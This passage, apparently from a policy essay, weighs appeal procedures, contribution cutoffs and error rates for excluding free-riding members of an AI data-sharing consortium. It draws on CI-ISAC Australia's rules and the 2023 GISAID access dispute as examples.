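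CI-ISAC's procedure is more independent but slower and potentially expensive. The CEO has six weeks to appoint a mediator everyone involved accepts. If there is an appeal, the steps before an arbitrator takes over can last another six weeks. Those 12 weeks don't include the mediation or arbitration itself. The complainant pays the mediator and the appellant pays the arbitrator, so a small university might give up a good case because it couldn't afford to continue.

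The arbitrator must publish orders and reasons to all members within 14 days, and these decisions guide later cases. In a consortium with a cutoff, if an arbitrator accepted that one hospital couldn't lawfully release its scans, other hospitals would know what evidence to provide. CI-ISAC Australia also doesn't expect members to share certain sensitive material, such as legally privileged information, which reduces the risk of punishing a member for obeying the law.

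CI-ISAC's termination clause lists a finding of breach, a recommendation from the arbitrator and harm to another member, but it is unclear whether the board needs all three to terminate a membership. A consortium should settle such questions before it needs to expel a member.

Neither procedure includes a temporary suspension or starts from a score. An AI consortium could treat a score below the cutoff as a complaint that its staff must prove. It could let the member keep ordinary access during a short appeal, but withhold sensitive material if there was evidence of a leak.

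A good appeal process can also justify a higher cutoff. In the worked example with 90 honest members and 10 free-riders, a cutoff of 36.8 removes 5.5 honest members and 6.7 free-riders. If all of them appeal, and the process readmits four in five of the honest members and one in ten of the free-riders, the consortium would exclude 1.1 honest members and keep 4 free-riders, for a total of about 5 errors. Without appeals, even the best cutoff results in 7 errors. Appeals would barely weaken the threat to free-riders, because the gap between their chance of exclusion and an honest member's would fall only from 61 to 59 percentage points.

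### The dispute over access to GISAID

GISAID, a database where laboratories share genetic sequences of influenza viruses and the coronavirus, shows what can happen when members disagree about whether someone broke a rule. Users must identify themselves and, among other conditions, agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data and make best efforts to collaborate with them.

In March 2023, an international group of scientists found sequences on GISAID that Chinese researchers had uploaded from samples taken at the Huanan market in Wuhan. The group published a report on what the sequences suggested about animals at the market and the origin of the pandemic. GISAID then suspended the scientists' access, saying they had broken the terms they accepted and had published despite knowing that the Chinese researchers had their own paper under review.

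The scientists denied breaking the terms. They said they had contacted the Chinese researchers and offered to work with them, and they thought the findings were too important to hold back.

GISAID had a serious reason to enforce its conditions. A laboratory that shares data before publishing risks losing credit to a faster or richer group, and without protection some laboratories might stop sharing. The scientists also had a serious case, because the conditions required them to try to collaborate, and the other side could refuse. Much of the dispute was about what counted as enough effort.

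*The "Invented Persona" behind a Key Pandemic Database* (Enserink and Cohen, 2023) reported that other scientists had also described losing access, in some cases after disagreements with GISAID. People who depend on a database may hesitate to criticise it if they fear losing access, whether or not that fear is justified.

The scientists were accused of misusing data, not of contributing too little, so the case doesn't help us set a contribution cutoff. But members of an AI consortium could easily have a similar argument over whether one of them made a "reasonable effort" to share. An independent reviewer could have examined the messages between the two groups and published a decision with reasons. That might not have satisfied both sides, but it would have made the condition clearer to other users.

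### What a consortium should be able to state

Before it excludes anyone, a consortium should be able to give its members five pieces of information about its cutoff.

- **What it measures.** Members should know what counts, over what period, and why the consortium chose that measure over the other standards of contribution. They should also know which current members would fail under each standard, at least as numbers of large and small members if names would reveal too much.

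- **How often it is wrong.** The consortium should estimate both false exclusions and false retentions, and give separate figures for members with unusual data or small capacity, because an average would hide the hospital's much higher risk. The estimates need a margin of error too. If an audit finds 20 honest members and none scored below the cutoff, the true rate of false exclusion could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent.

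- **How it weighs the errors.** Every cutoff implies a judgement about costs, even if nobody discussed one. With the worked example's base rate of 10 per cent, a cutoff of 40 makes sense only if keeping a free-rider does about 4.6 times as much harm as excluding an honest member. The consortium should say whether it believes that, how it estimated the base rate, and whether it counted harm to patients, users and other outsiders. If it relies on deterrence instead, it should say how much it thinks members gain by free-riding.

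- **How it allows for capacity.** A member should know what evidence would show that it has little to give, has nothing to report, or can't lawfully share. The consortium should say who sees that evidence and how often the member must renew it. If it makes no allowance and charges a flat minimum, it should say so before the member joins.

- **How to appeal.** The member needs the score, the data behind it and enough time to respond. Someone who doesn't compete with it should decide the appeal by a fixed date and give reasons. The consortium should also state who pays, what access the member keeps in the meantime, and how it will restore the member's access and record if the exclusion was a mistake.
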